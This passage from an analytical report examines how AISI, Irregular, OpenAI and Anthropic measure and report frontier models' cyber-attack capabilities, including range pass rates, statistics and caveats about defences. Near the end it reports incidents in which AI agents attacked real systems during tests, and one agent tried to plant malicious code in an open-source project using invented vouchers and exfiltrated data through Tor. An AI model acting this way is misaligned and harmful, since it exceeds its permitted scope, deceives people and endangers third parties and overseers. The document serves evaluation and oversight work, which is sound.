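The two margins probably differ only because they follow different reporting conventions. If ±8.0 is one standard error, the 95% margin is 1.96 × 8.0, or 15.7 points, almost the same as OpenAI's 15.9. A reader who compared the printed margins directly would think AISI had halved its uncertainty in a week, which would normally take about four times as many tasks.

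New attempts or a different checkpoint would explain both the five extra successes and the extra completed run on the range. A change of tasks or scoring is unlikely to explain the extra successes, because GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% in both OpenAI's card and The Decoder's account of the post.

Even this small change reversed a ranking. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had the second-highest pass@1 of any model AISI had tested. A week later it ranked first, with 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, and Axios wrote that it had outperformed Mythos on these tasks. The lead is three successes on a set of 105 attempts, and AISI said the gap was within the margin of error.

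AISI's figure for Mythos Preview also changed, from 73% in mid-April to 68.6% by 30 April. If both figures cover the same 21 tasks, successes fell from 77 to 72, a drop as large as GPT-5.5's rise. Both figures came from AISI, so a tester's numbers can change between posts without any developer summarising them in the meantime.

Some figures seem to conflict only because they cover different tasks. In May, AISI reported success rates near 100% for both models on the six longest tasks in its suite, which would each take an expert eight hours or more, even with a much smaller token budget. The 71.4% covers a different selection, the expert tier, so the two figures don't imply that GPT-5.5 improved between April and May.

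### The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview

Only the May results for Mythos Preview have a documented explanation for the difference. They came from a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI noted that capability can jump sharply without a new model release, since later versions of the same model can also change AISI's estimates.

The new checkpoint may not account for the whole difference. By the test above, chance alone could easily produce a gap between 3 of 10 and 6 of 10. Results on Cooling Tower also improved, which makes a real improvement more plausible, but neither AISI nor Anthropic said how many attempts on that range failed in April. If ten did, the earlier checkpoint could still have had a success rate as high as 31% and might have finished the range with a few more tries.

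In its April card, Anthropic wrote that an early snapshot of the model could not solve the industrial range. Some weeks later, a newer checkpoint with the same name had solved it three times. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had also given this checkpoint to its partners, so the card understated the capabilities of the model they were using, although it was accurate for the version AISI had tested.

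OpenAI's own test scores have also changed for the same model name. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI scored that model 0.979 for safely handling requests about violent wrongdoing. In the GPT-5.6 card, the same model scored 0.940 in that category, so its failure rate rose from 2.1% to 6.0%. Three older models have identical scores in that category in both cards. OpenAI warns that comparison values come from recent snapshots of earlier models and may differ from those in previous cards. It also notes that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so the snapshot may not be the only cause.

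### Whether the developers revised their cards

On 31 May, the web version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* still gave the range result as 1 of 10, although AISI had by then published both 2 of 10 and 3 of 10. OpenAI had revised other parts of the card. In a note dated 24 April, it announced additional information about safeguards for developers who use the model through its programming interface. It also corrected the mistaken reference to GPT-5.4 Thinking, but didn't mention that correction in the note. Readers therefore have to compare the two versions to find every change.

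OpenAI probably knew about the new figure. It has said that it reviews and approves what its outside testers publish, and if that applied to AISI's post, OpenAI saw the 2 of 10 result before the public did. But it may have regarded the card as a record of the evidence it had at launch, and the extra successes would probably not have changed its assessment of the model's risk.

Anthropic keeps more detailed change logs. For the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, it listed each correction it made on 11 June, including a wrong effort setting on one benchmark and a switch from British to American spelling. For the Mythos Preview card, it listed a round of corrections on 8 April, and the wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview* mentions another on 14 April. Both rounds came weeks before the May results, so neither could have covered the newer checkpoint. These records don't show whether Anthropic added anything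 later.

Developers have a good reason not to change the old figures. A system card explains a release decision, so replacing 1 of 10 with 3 of 10 would make it look as if the developer had known the higher figure when it decided. A dated note beside the original would avoid this. The case for a note is stronger for Cooling Tower, where the later result turned a reported failure into a success, than for GPT-5.5, where 1 of 10 and 3 of 10 support much the same conclusion.

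## What "solved" and "network attack simulation" mean in different cards

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports an average success rate of 98% on "Network Attack Simulation". On the next page, it reports that the model finished a "corporate-network attack simulation" in 1 of 10 attempts. The results are compatible because the tests have little in common beyond the name. The 98% is Irregular's result on short tasks that each test a single skill, and the 1 of 10 is AISI's result on The Last Ones, a full cyber range.

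Anthropic had used the phrase "corporate network attack simulation" two weeks earlier, in its April card, and also meant a full range. AISI describes The Last Ones in the same words. A reader who went from Anthropic's card to OpenAI's could easily think that GPT-5.5 almost always succeeds at an attack that Mythos Preview had just become the first model to finish. This confusion is more likely with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, which reports a score of 100% in network attack simulation without explaining what the tasks are.

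### Irregular's short tasks

Irregular calls the short tasks Atomic Challenges. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a post on the strongest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the company defines them as tasks with a single objective and sorts them into three groups:

- Network Attack Simulation covers jobs such as mapping a network and dealing with firewalls and file servers.
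- Vulnerability Research and Exploitation covers finding flaws in programs and turning them into attacks.
- Evasion covers getting past tools that detect intruders.

The three groups together contain 22 medium and hard tasks. Each task is narrow in scope, but some take a lot of work. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4, Irregular gave the model up to 1,000 turns per task.

In its posts on GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Irregular called the first group "network security", a clearer name because it doesn't suggest a complete attack. OpenAI used "Network Attack Simulation" in its cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a label Irregular had already used in its post on GPT-5.2-Codex and used again for GPT-5.6 Sol.

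### How CyScenarioBench works

Irregular tests longer attacks in a separate suite. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the designers start from a real intrusion and work out which decisions the attacker faced. They turn these into an attack tree, a diagram whose branches are possible routes to the goal, with each step listing what the attacker must already have. Then they build a new network to match the tree. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

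The networks have features that The Last Ones lacks, such as monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. Simulated employees reply to the model's messages, and some are easier to deceive than others. In some scenarios the model has to extract login details from a meeting recording.

Irregular defines three levels of test: a single task, a path along one branch of the tree, and a campaign, which is a whole attack with several possible routes. It doesn't say which level the scenarios in OpenAI's cards belong to, but in later posts it describes them as full attack workflows, so they are much closer to a cyber range than the Atomic Challenges are.

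The table gives each result as OpenAI or Irregular first published it. Test conditions varied, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | Network Attack Simulation | Evasion | Scenarios solved at least once | Average success rate on scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 49% | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 53% | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 48% | 5 of 11 | 11% |
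| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 54% | 7 of 11 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 56% | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 | 59% |

A model can do well on the short tasks and still fail every scenario. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex reports that the model often found a plausible way in, but then lost coherence over several stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex describes the same problem in that model and calls it a "composition gap".

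Part of the gap arises because small failure rates on single steps compound over a long attack. If a scenario needed 20 steps in a row and the model had an 86% chance of completing each, with no retries, it would finish only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). The 20 is arbitrary, and a real attempt allows retries.

The network score was also already near its maximum with GPT-5.5. It rose two points, to 100%, between that model and Astra, while the average success rate on scenarios more than doubled, to 59%. The network score in the Astra card therefore adds very little to what readers knew in April, and the scenario success rate is the more useful figure.

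### What counts as solved

Irregular counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and it also reports the average success rate over attempts. OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each of its own 15 cyber ranges and counts a range as passed if at least one attempt succeeds. It then reports the share of ranges passed.

Results under the at-least-once rule depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, a model fails all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

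| True success rate per attempt | Chance of "solved" in 5 attempts | Chance of a pass in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 5% | 23% | 56% |
| 10% | 41% | 81% |
| 30% | 83% | 99.7% |

A model that succeeds in only 10% of attempts would thus pass OpenAI's rule about 81% of the time. With that success rate on all 15 ranges, it would pass about 12 on average, which is how many GPT-5.3-Codex passed. GPT-5.3-Codex may have been far more reliable than that, but the pass rate doesn't show whether it was.

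Failures are ambiguous too. No successes in 16 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 21%, using the same 95% interval as for AISI's results. On a range called Leaked Token, GPT-5.2-Codex passed, the newer GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed. The two that failed may have been worse at this attack, but four models that each succeed in 5% of attempts could easily produce the same sequence. OpenAI also called GPT-5.4's overall result of 73% "a step down" from GPT-5.3-Codex's 80%. The difference is one range, and a single successful attempt might have eliminated it.

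GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 ranges, or 93%. Under the same rule, its 1 of 10 on The Last Ones would also count as a pass, as would the 7 of 10 that AISI later recorded for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI has a reason to score its ranges this way, because counting rare successes is the cautious choice for a safety test. It also measures consistency, which it lists among the skills attackers needed in past severe incidents, but it does so by averaging over three attempts on CVE-Bench, a set of tests on flaws in web applications. So it had no published measure of how reliably its models complete a network attack on its own ranges. By the time of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had dropped those ranges from its list of cyber tests.

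### GPT-5.5 on CyScenarioBench

GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 scenarios, or 64%, but its average success rate across all 11 was 26%. The four unsolved scenarios count as 0%, so if each scenario is weighted equally, the model's average success rate on the seven that OpenAI lists as solved was about 41% (0.26 × 11 ÷ 7).

If every scenario had a 26% chance of success on each attempt, the formula would give about seven solved after three or four attempts per scenario, and nearly all eleven after sixteen. So either Irregular made only a few attempts per scenario, some scenarios were much harder than others, or both. Readers can't tell which because neither company gives the number of attempts.

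The count of solved scenarios makes a model look more reliable than it is, but it can also hide improvement. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the count rose from 5 to 7, while the average nearly tripled, from 9% to 26%. (OpenAI gave GPT-5.4's average as 11% in that model's own card and 9% in the next one, without explaining the change.) GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 7, including one that GPT-5.5 had not. If GPT-5.5's count was still 7, Sol must have failed one that GPT-5.5 had solved.

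### OpenAI's summaries and Irregular's posts

AISI's post has the numbers that Anthropic's card lacks. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's card has all the scores, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* has none.

- On the short tasks, OpenAI reports 98%, 92% and 54% for the three groups. Irregular reports strong performance in the first two. Both state that the model solved every task at least once.
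- On CyScenarioBench, OpenAI reports 7 of 11 against 5 for GPT-5.4, and 26% against 9%. Irregular reports only that GPT-5.5 solved more than GPT-5.4.
- On cost, OpenAI reports that the price of a successful scenario fell by a factor of 2.7. Irregular reports that it fell.

Readers therefore can't check OpenAI's figures against Irregular's. Irregular did publish scores for GPT-5.3-Codex and again from GPT-5.6 Sol onwards, so it has no general rule against publishing them.

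OpenAI left out qualifications that Irregular included in its post. OpenAI writes that the model "can even assist highly skilled operators", whereas Irregular limits this help to precise, narrow subtasks. Without that limit, the model looks more useful to experts than Irregular found it. Irregular also warns that its results measure "assisted reasoning" and not how well the model would do in a real attack. Omitting this warning is less serious, because Irregular put nearly the same sentence in its two previous posts, so it reveals little about GPT-5.5 in particular.

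For Astra, both companies published scores. The post is Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Result for Astra | OpenAI's card | Irregular's post |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios solved at least once | 9 of 10, against 6 for Sol | 9 of 10, no figure for Sol |
| Average success rate on scenarios | 59%, up 32 points | 59%, against 27% for Sol |
| Short tasks solved at least once | 20 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
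| Network Attack Simulation | 100% | 100%, against 94% for Sol |
| Vulnerability Research and Exploitation | 100% | 100%, against 85% for Sol |
| Evasion | 52% | 52%, against 51% for Sol |
| FrontierCyber | 86 of 226, against 34 for Sol | The same, with rates for each level of difficulty |
| Fully hardened targets | No successful attack | No successful attack |
| State of the browser | Not given | Content sandbox disabled |

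The two sets of numbers match wherever both exist. OpenAI leaves out Sol's scores on the short tasks, and the evasion score means much less without them. Irregular calls evasion "essentially unchanged" between the two models. All six models since GPT-5.2-Codex have scored between 48% and 56% on evasion, while nearly everything else improved. Evasion matters a lot to a real attacker, but The Last Ones hardly tests it because nobody defends that network.

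Both of the short tasks that Astra never solved must also be evasion tasks, since it averaged 100% in the other two groups. Sol had solved all 22 at least once when Irregular first tested it. Astra's averages were higher than Sol's in all three groups, but a reader who saw only the number of tasks solved at least once would think Astra was slightly worse.

### A missing scenario and a disabled sandbox

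The number of scenarios fell from 11 in the GPT-5.6 card to 10 in the Astra card, and neither company explains why. Sol solved 7 of 11 in the first card and 6 of 10 in the second, with average success rates of 28% and 27%. If Irregular removed one scenario and kept Sol's other results, the removed scenario was one that Sol had solved in very roughly 40% of attempts (28% of 11 is 3.1, 27% of 10 is 2.7, and the difference is 0.4). The change hardly affects the comparison between Sol and Astra, because Irregular reports both models' averages together.

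Removing a scenario can't explain the other changes in Sol's scores. Its scores on the short tasks fell from 98%, 91% and 56% to 94%, 85% and 51% in the Astra post, so Irregular probably ran Sol again. In the Astra card, OpenAI says Irregular reported testing without public internet access, after an Irregular environment connected to the real web by mistake in July. Testing without internet access might lower some scores, but that is a guess, and Sol's result on FrontierCyber rose from 19 of 197 to 34 of 226.

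Someone who compares only the two cards will use the older scores and get the size of the improvement wrong. In vulnerability research, Astra's lead over Sol looks like 9 points, but it is 15 in Irregular's comparison.

FrontierCyber is Irregular's suite of tests on real software and devices, where the model has to find its own way to attack them. OpenAI writes that Astra's successful attacks included zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular notes that the browser's content sandbox was switched off for the browser attack. This sandbox confines a web page's code, so an attacker who takes over that code still can't control the rest of the computer. Irregular explains that a complete attack on an ordinary browser would need another flaw to escape the sandbox.

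OpenAI's summary doesn't mention that the sandbox was disabled in Irregular's test, so a reader could reasonably conclude that Astra had broken into a normal browser. The omission has less effect on the card as a whole, because OpenAI also reports that Astra escaped a browser's sandbox in a separate test by OpenAI's own experts, first on a version that lacked some protections and then, after 12 more hours, on the official release. OpenAI explained the weaker version in its own test, so mentioning the disabled sandbox in Irregular's would have been consistent.

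OpenAI also left out Irregular's contrasting judgement that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". It kept the next finding in Irregular's post, that Astra did not break into any fully hardened target.

### Irregular as a partner of the companies it tests

OpenAI calls Irregular one of its testing partners and plans to contribute to a white paper Irregular is writing on how to run cyber tests safely. Irregular has a commercial interest in keeping such partners, which could influence what it tests and how it words the results.

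It's hard to predict which way a bias would go. A developer about to launch a model may want to hear that it isn't too dangerous, but may also want it to look much more capable than the last one. Irregular also develops defences against AI attacks, so it stands to gain if people find the results alarming.

Irregular's posts show some closeness to OpenAI. In its posts on Sol and Astra, Irregular praises OpenAI's commitment to testing and security. *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and the posts before and after it include a note describing OpenAI's "High" risk rating as a conservative posture. OpenAI gave much the same reason for the rating in its GPT-5.4 card. A tester does not need to explain a decision on the developer's behalf, and readers may mistake the note for an independent opinion.

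Irregular's posts also don't say who approved them. METR (2026) opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. OpenAI probably reviewed Irregular's posts too.

Irregular has also published results that a developer would be unlikely to advertise. It reported that GPT-5.3-Codex finished no scenarios and performed much like earlier models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, at a similar or slightly higher cost per success, and OpenAI's summary omits the cost. With Astra, Irregular avoided making the browser attack sound more impressive than it was.

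These examples are good evidence that Irregular doesn't exaggerate what new models can do. They are weaker evidence that it doesn't understate what models can do, because a developer that wants to release a model may welcome a list of its limits. Irregular's judgement that Astra could endanger real systems is evidence against understatement, as is its remark that GPT-5.5 sometimes used niche knowledge that most experts lack.

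AISI's results offer a partial check on Irregular's. According to OpenAI's card, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts on AISI's range, The Last Ones, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. By Fisher's test, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Irregular saw an increase of only about 3 points on its scenarios. It may have understated the improvement, but the two also ran different tests. Sol could have become better at the kind of attack in AISI's range without improving much at deceiving employees or avoiding monitoring tools.

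Outsiders cannot settle this by repeating Irregular's tests, because the scenarios are private. But Irregular could publish the number of attempts and successes for each scenario without revealing its contents. Readers could then see whether Astra's 59% comes from moderate success on all the scenarios or from near-certain success on some and repeated failure on others.

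## The caveat that a real network would be harder to attack

AISI and both developers warn readers that real networks have defences that the ranges lack. Many readers conclude that a range result says little about real attacks. To reach that conclusion they need an argument like this one:

- Premise 1: The range has no defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms.
- Premise 2: Real targets have these things.
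- Premise 3: They would stop the model.
- Conclusion: Success on the range says little about real attacks.

The testers and developers claim less than this. In its April post on Mythos Preview, AISI asserts premise 1 in full but premise 2 only for some targets, writing that the missing features are "often present" in real environments. On premise 3, it says only that it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Anthropic and OpenAI also qualify premise 2 with "often", and neither predicts what would happen if the defences were present.

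Without premise 3, the argument supports a much weaker conclusion. A test without defenders can't show whether the model would beat them. AISI and the developers don't supply premise 3, so anyone who finds the caveat reassuring is assuming it.

### Where the caveat came from

Ghanem raised this concern in 2025, before the results. Anthropic printed the caveat for Mythos Preview a few days before AISI's post, but AISI probably wrote it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card credited AISI with almost the same sentence, including the same three examples of a "weak security posture": no active defences, minimal monitoring and slow response.

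The accounts carry different parts of the caveat.

| Account | Defensive tools missing | Model starts inside the network | No penalty for alarms | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April card | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The model "is capable" of such attacks |
| AISI, April post | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model is "at least capable" of them |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 card | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | The result "may indicate" the capability |
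| AISI, May post | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Effect on defended systems unknown |

OpenAI's version is closer to AISI's than Anthropic's is, because it keeps the condition about starting access. Its phrase "may indicate" is also better, because any conclusion about real companies goes beyond the range results and is equally uncertain for both models.

Neither card mentions that the range has no penalty for setting off alarms, which is a separate issue from the missing tools. A defender on a real network who sees an alert can disconnect the attacker, but on the range the model can noisily scan every machine and guess passwords without that risk. The test therefore never rewards it for being quiet.

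The phrase "slow response" also slightly overstates the result. Nobody responds to attacks on The Last Ones, so the range can't show how a model would do against a company that responds slowly. In its May post, AISI called the ranges "undefended", which is more accurate than "weakly defended", the term in its April conclusion.

### How common weak networks are

Premise 2 depends on what share of real companies have working defences, and none of these accounts gives that figure. Anthropic writes that the ranges contain weaknesses "frequently found" in real deployments, and OpenAI calls them common in production systems, but neither cites data. If they are right, the ranges are more realistic than the caveat suggests.

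Even if the individual weaknesses are common, whole networks like The Last Ones may not be. A company may have an outdated server and a reused password, but exploiting one may not help an attacker exploit the other. Range designers place each weakness where the attacker will need it.

Even careful organisations have some weaknesses. In July, AISI reported that its staff had spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, and had found and fixed several real ones. Because AISI was searching its own system, the result doesn't show that an outsider could have exploited the mistakes, but it makes it hard to believe that real systems are generally free of them.

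The share of weak networks also matters less because attackers can choose their targets. Suppose a criminal group has stolen passwords for 1,000 small companies, 100 of them undefended, and its model completes 30% of its attacks on those 100 but fails against all the others. The group can expect 30 successful attacks. At $400 a run, it would pay about $13,000 per success if it attacked every company, and about $1,300 if it could identify the undefended ones beforehand. So if most companies have good defences, each success may cost the attacker more, but the undefended companies are no safer.

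By contrast, the range result alone gives a well-defended company little reason for alarm. The caveat limits which companies the result applies to.

Ranges and real networks also differ in size, which the argument above leaves out. The Last Ones has about 20 machines. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested a model-driven attacker on eight scenarios from MHBench, an open-source range platform. It solved all the small and medium ones but captured only 67 of the 164 flags overall, so it struggled with the larger networks even though nobody was defending them. But it gained control of the domain, the system that manages a network's accounts and permissions, on every professional training range they tried, even though these were divided into several segments. They also cite an earlier test, ARTEMIS, in which a team of AI agents searched a real university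 network of 8,000 machines for weaknesses and did better than nine of ten human participants.

### What alarms could do to a long attack

An attack with many steps gives defenders many chances to notice it. Suppose each of the 32 steps on The Last Ones had the same independent chance q of setting off an alarm that ended the attack. The model would avoid detection through all 32 steps with probability (1 − q)³². The last column applies this to a model that finishes 60% of its attempts without monitoring, as the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint did.

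| Chance that a step ends the attack | Chance of passing all 32 steps | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 43% |
| 2% | 52% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

So premise 3 depends heavily on how good detection is, which The Last Ones doesn't measure. The model almost never succeeds when detection is good, but its success rate falls only modestly when detection is poor.

There is some evidence that current agents leave many detectable traces. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of language models as simulated attackers, reports that its agents repeatedly ran PowerShell commands, tried to read the part of Windows that holds login secrets, and logged in with stolen password hashes (scrambled passwords that some systems accept in place of the real ones). Standard detection tools look for all of these. But an alert only helps if someone acts on it, and the study didn't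 measure how many of the traces would have produced a confident alert.

Noise in a test without penalties for detection is also weak evidence about how a model behaves when stealth matters, because nothing in the test rewarded stealth. The same model might attack more quietly if the operator told it to avoid detection, or it might try and fail.

OpenAI has tested this on a small scale. One of the 15 ranges in the GPT-5.5 card, EDR Evasion, is named after endpoint detection and response, software that watches individual machines for suspicious activity and can block it. The model must break into a second machine, find the network's detection rules there, and use them to avoid the defences. If it trips too many defences at once, the range temporarily locks it out. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed this range, and GPT-5.5 passed.

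That is a counterexample to the strongest form of premise 3, that defences always stop the model. The counterexample is limited because the model needs to succeed only once in 16 attempts to pass, it can find the rules, and the lockout is temporary. A real security team that noticed an intruder would be unlikely to let it back in after a pause.

The results from Irregular are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on short evasion tasks, but its average success rate was more than double Sol's on CyScenarioBench, which tests longer attacks against monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. If poor evasion were what held models back, the two models' scores on longer attacks should also have been similar. The monitoring in those scenarios may be easier to avoid than the tools in the short tasks, or a model that plans better may need to evade less. Either way,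 the lack of improvement in evasion is weak evidence that defences will keep stopping new models.

CyScenarioBench can also be used to roughly compare developers. Epoch AI collected average success rates of 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers are comparable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%. So by June, several models could sometimes complete a long attack on a simulated network that reacted to them.

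### Ranges with defenders in them

The most direct test of premise 3 is to run the same attack with and without a defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this in April 2026, using a second AI model as a defender that could repair weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. They tried three arrangements on MHBench: one defender at a bottleneck in the network, one on every machine, and one central defender with full control of every machine.

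With the best arrangement, the attacker's share of captured flags fell from 100% to zero on both a 6-machine and a 30-machine network. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines when the network was undefended and none when Claude Opus 4.6 defended it. On a simulated company network, the same defender didn't keep the attacker out, but it slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of captured machines by 45%.

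The quality of the defender mattered a lot on that last network. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of its own systems. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines (85%), the same number as with no defender. The paper's headline claim that defenders reduce attacker success to between 0% and 55% doesn't cover this case.

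These results are good evidence that defences can stop a capable model, but weaker evidence that a typical company's defences would. Few small companies have a tireless defender with full control of every machine who can start repairs as soon as an attack begins. The people who ran the study also have a commercial interest in it, since most of them work for Alias Robotics, a security company, and three work for CYBER RANGES, which sells training ranges.

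Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that this kind of range will stay useful because attackers and defenders improve together as models improve. Their argument holds only where both sides use models of similar strength. The company network shows what can happen when they don't, and a small business with no AI defender would be even worse off.

AISI took longer to publish results of its own. In April it planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time response, and warned that undefended ranges would soon fail to distinguish between the best models. No title in AISI's list of posts up to late October mentions results on a defended range. The closest was Doing Life, which has antivirus software but nobody to respond to an attack. In July, while comparing a new range with an existing one, AISI discovered that agents had attacked real targets and stopped all related evaluations.

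By December it had results from Zero Energy, the hardened range that both Astra models solved in every completed run. This is the strongest evidence so far against premise 3. In April nobody knew whether a model could get through a patched, well-configured network, and eight months later two models did so reliably in a test that AISI had designed to be hard.

A network can be well patched and configured and still have nobody watching it for attacks. The result is evidence of how the model fares against detection and response only to the extent that it had to get past tools or people that acted on alarms. Realistic tests of detection and response are difficult to run, partly because commercial detection software acts on its own and can change its behaviour during a test.

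### Epoch AI's review and the attack on hardened software

Defenders also rely on software without known flaws, and the evidence on this point comes mostly from tests on single programs. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether people were overrating Mythos Preview. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found the April version of the model about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

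Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Few test attacks on defended networks, and the index includes AISI's undefended ranges, so the seven-month figure doesn't directly address the caveat. The index is relevant to one part of it, patching. A company that installs every update is protected against known flaws, but less so if attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours of learning about it. Epoch AI similarly concluded that companies would need to patch much faster if models like this became widely available.

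Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the model found only one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's code is among the most heavily checked in the world, so this is a small piece of evidence for premise 3, at least for the best-maintained software in spring 2026.

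Epoch AI also discussed a popular argument against the alarm over Mythos. GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many benchmarks, and no catastrophe had followed its public release. The same fact could support premise 3. But the review appeared only seven weeks after the release, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and monitored its use. The absence of a catastrophe could be due to those safeguards, to the defences of real networks, or to attackers needing more time.

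The caveat soon became much weaker for hardened software. In April, OpenAI let GPT-5.5 search well-protected programs, including browsers, for several days at a time. The model found credible flaws but never built a complete working attack, which OpenAI blamed on the model's judgement about which leads to pursue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra did build one. When a hardened browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

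A browser on one computer is still a much smaller target than a company. The attacks in OpenAI's post don't involve a security team, and Irregular's tests of the same model included no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But someone who relied on the caveat in April because they believed models only beat outdated software would have been wrong within five months.

### Real systems that models attacked during tests

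In July 2026, several tests went wrong in ways that give some evidence about real defences. OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark for building attacks, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now uses that incident to design its own safety tests. In the test at Irregular, an OpenAI model broke into a real website by mistake. In both cases, models got into real organisations' systems that had not been built to be attacked.

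In the most serious case from the AISI incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who also suspected it opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

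The maintainer noticed the unsanctioned activity before AISI's security team did, even though AISI specialises in dangerous AI. The activity began on 25 July, and the team didn't notice it until 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

Three incidents can't establish a success rate, and none of them was a fair test of a company's defences. But they rule out the simplest version of premise 3, that real systems' ordinary protections are enough to stop a model. They also show that some defences work without advanced technology, since the code reviewer only had to be suspicious.

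### Help that a real attacker might not have

A second form of the caveat concerns the attacker instead of the target. A test may give the model help it wouldn't have in a real attack, such as tools, a hint about where to look, or part of the solution. If the model succeeds only because of this help, the result overstates what the model could do alone.

This objection is weak for The Last Ones. Anyone can download Kali Linux, so a real attacker would have most of the same tools. The significant help is the starting position inside the network, which an attacker would have to steal, buy or obtain some other way.

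Tests of exploit-building give the model much more help. According to the GPT-6 Astra card (OpenAI, 2026), the model in ExploitBench receives a short description of a known flaw, the source code, and the change that fixed it, but not a working attack. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found, and the browser runs without its process sandbox and some other protections. A high score on either test shows that a model can finish an attack when someone has pointed it to the flaw.

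Including useful bugs in a test doesn't always raise a model's score. When Anthropic removed the two most useful bugs from the Firefox test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. Anthropic says this weaker model could recognise the two bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, so it wasted its attempts on them.

Training data can also raise a model's score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that this is too high because the model's training data may have included old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

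Irregular's FrontierCyber suite removes most of the help, since its tasks have no planted flaw and no set route. Irregular reports these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the predicted difficulty is only a rough guide. The results still show that the model's skill doesn't depend on hints, although it failed most of the medium and hard tasks and all of the elite ones.

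How much the help matters depends on the attacker. A novice who gives a model a goal and leaves it to work alone can't supply hints, so only the unaided results apply to that threat. An experienced criminal can supply a plan, point out a promising flaw and correct the model's mistakes. For that attacker, a test with hints may be more realistic, and a test without them may understate the danger.

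## Caveats about token limits, model versions and cheating

The absence of defenders affects only how a range score applies to real companies, while other caveats concern whether the score is accurate for the model. A test understates a model's ability if the model would have got further with more tokens, or if the tester had an early, weaker version. It overstates that ability if the model reached the goal by a forbidden shortcut. It also overstates what the public could do with the released product if the tester switched off safeguards that the product has. A developer can mislead readers without writing anything false by printing only the caveats that suggest the score is too low, or only those that suggest it is too high.

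### How a token budget limits a range score

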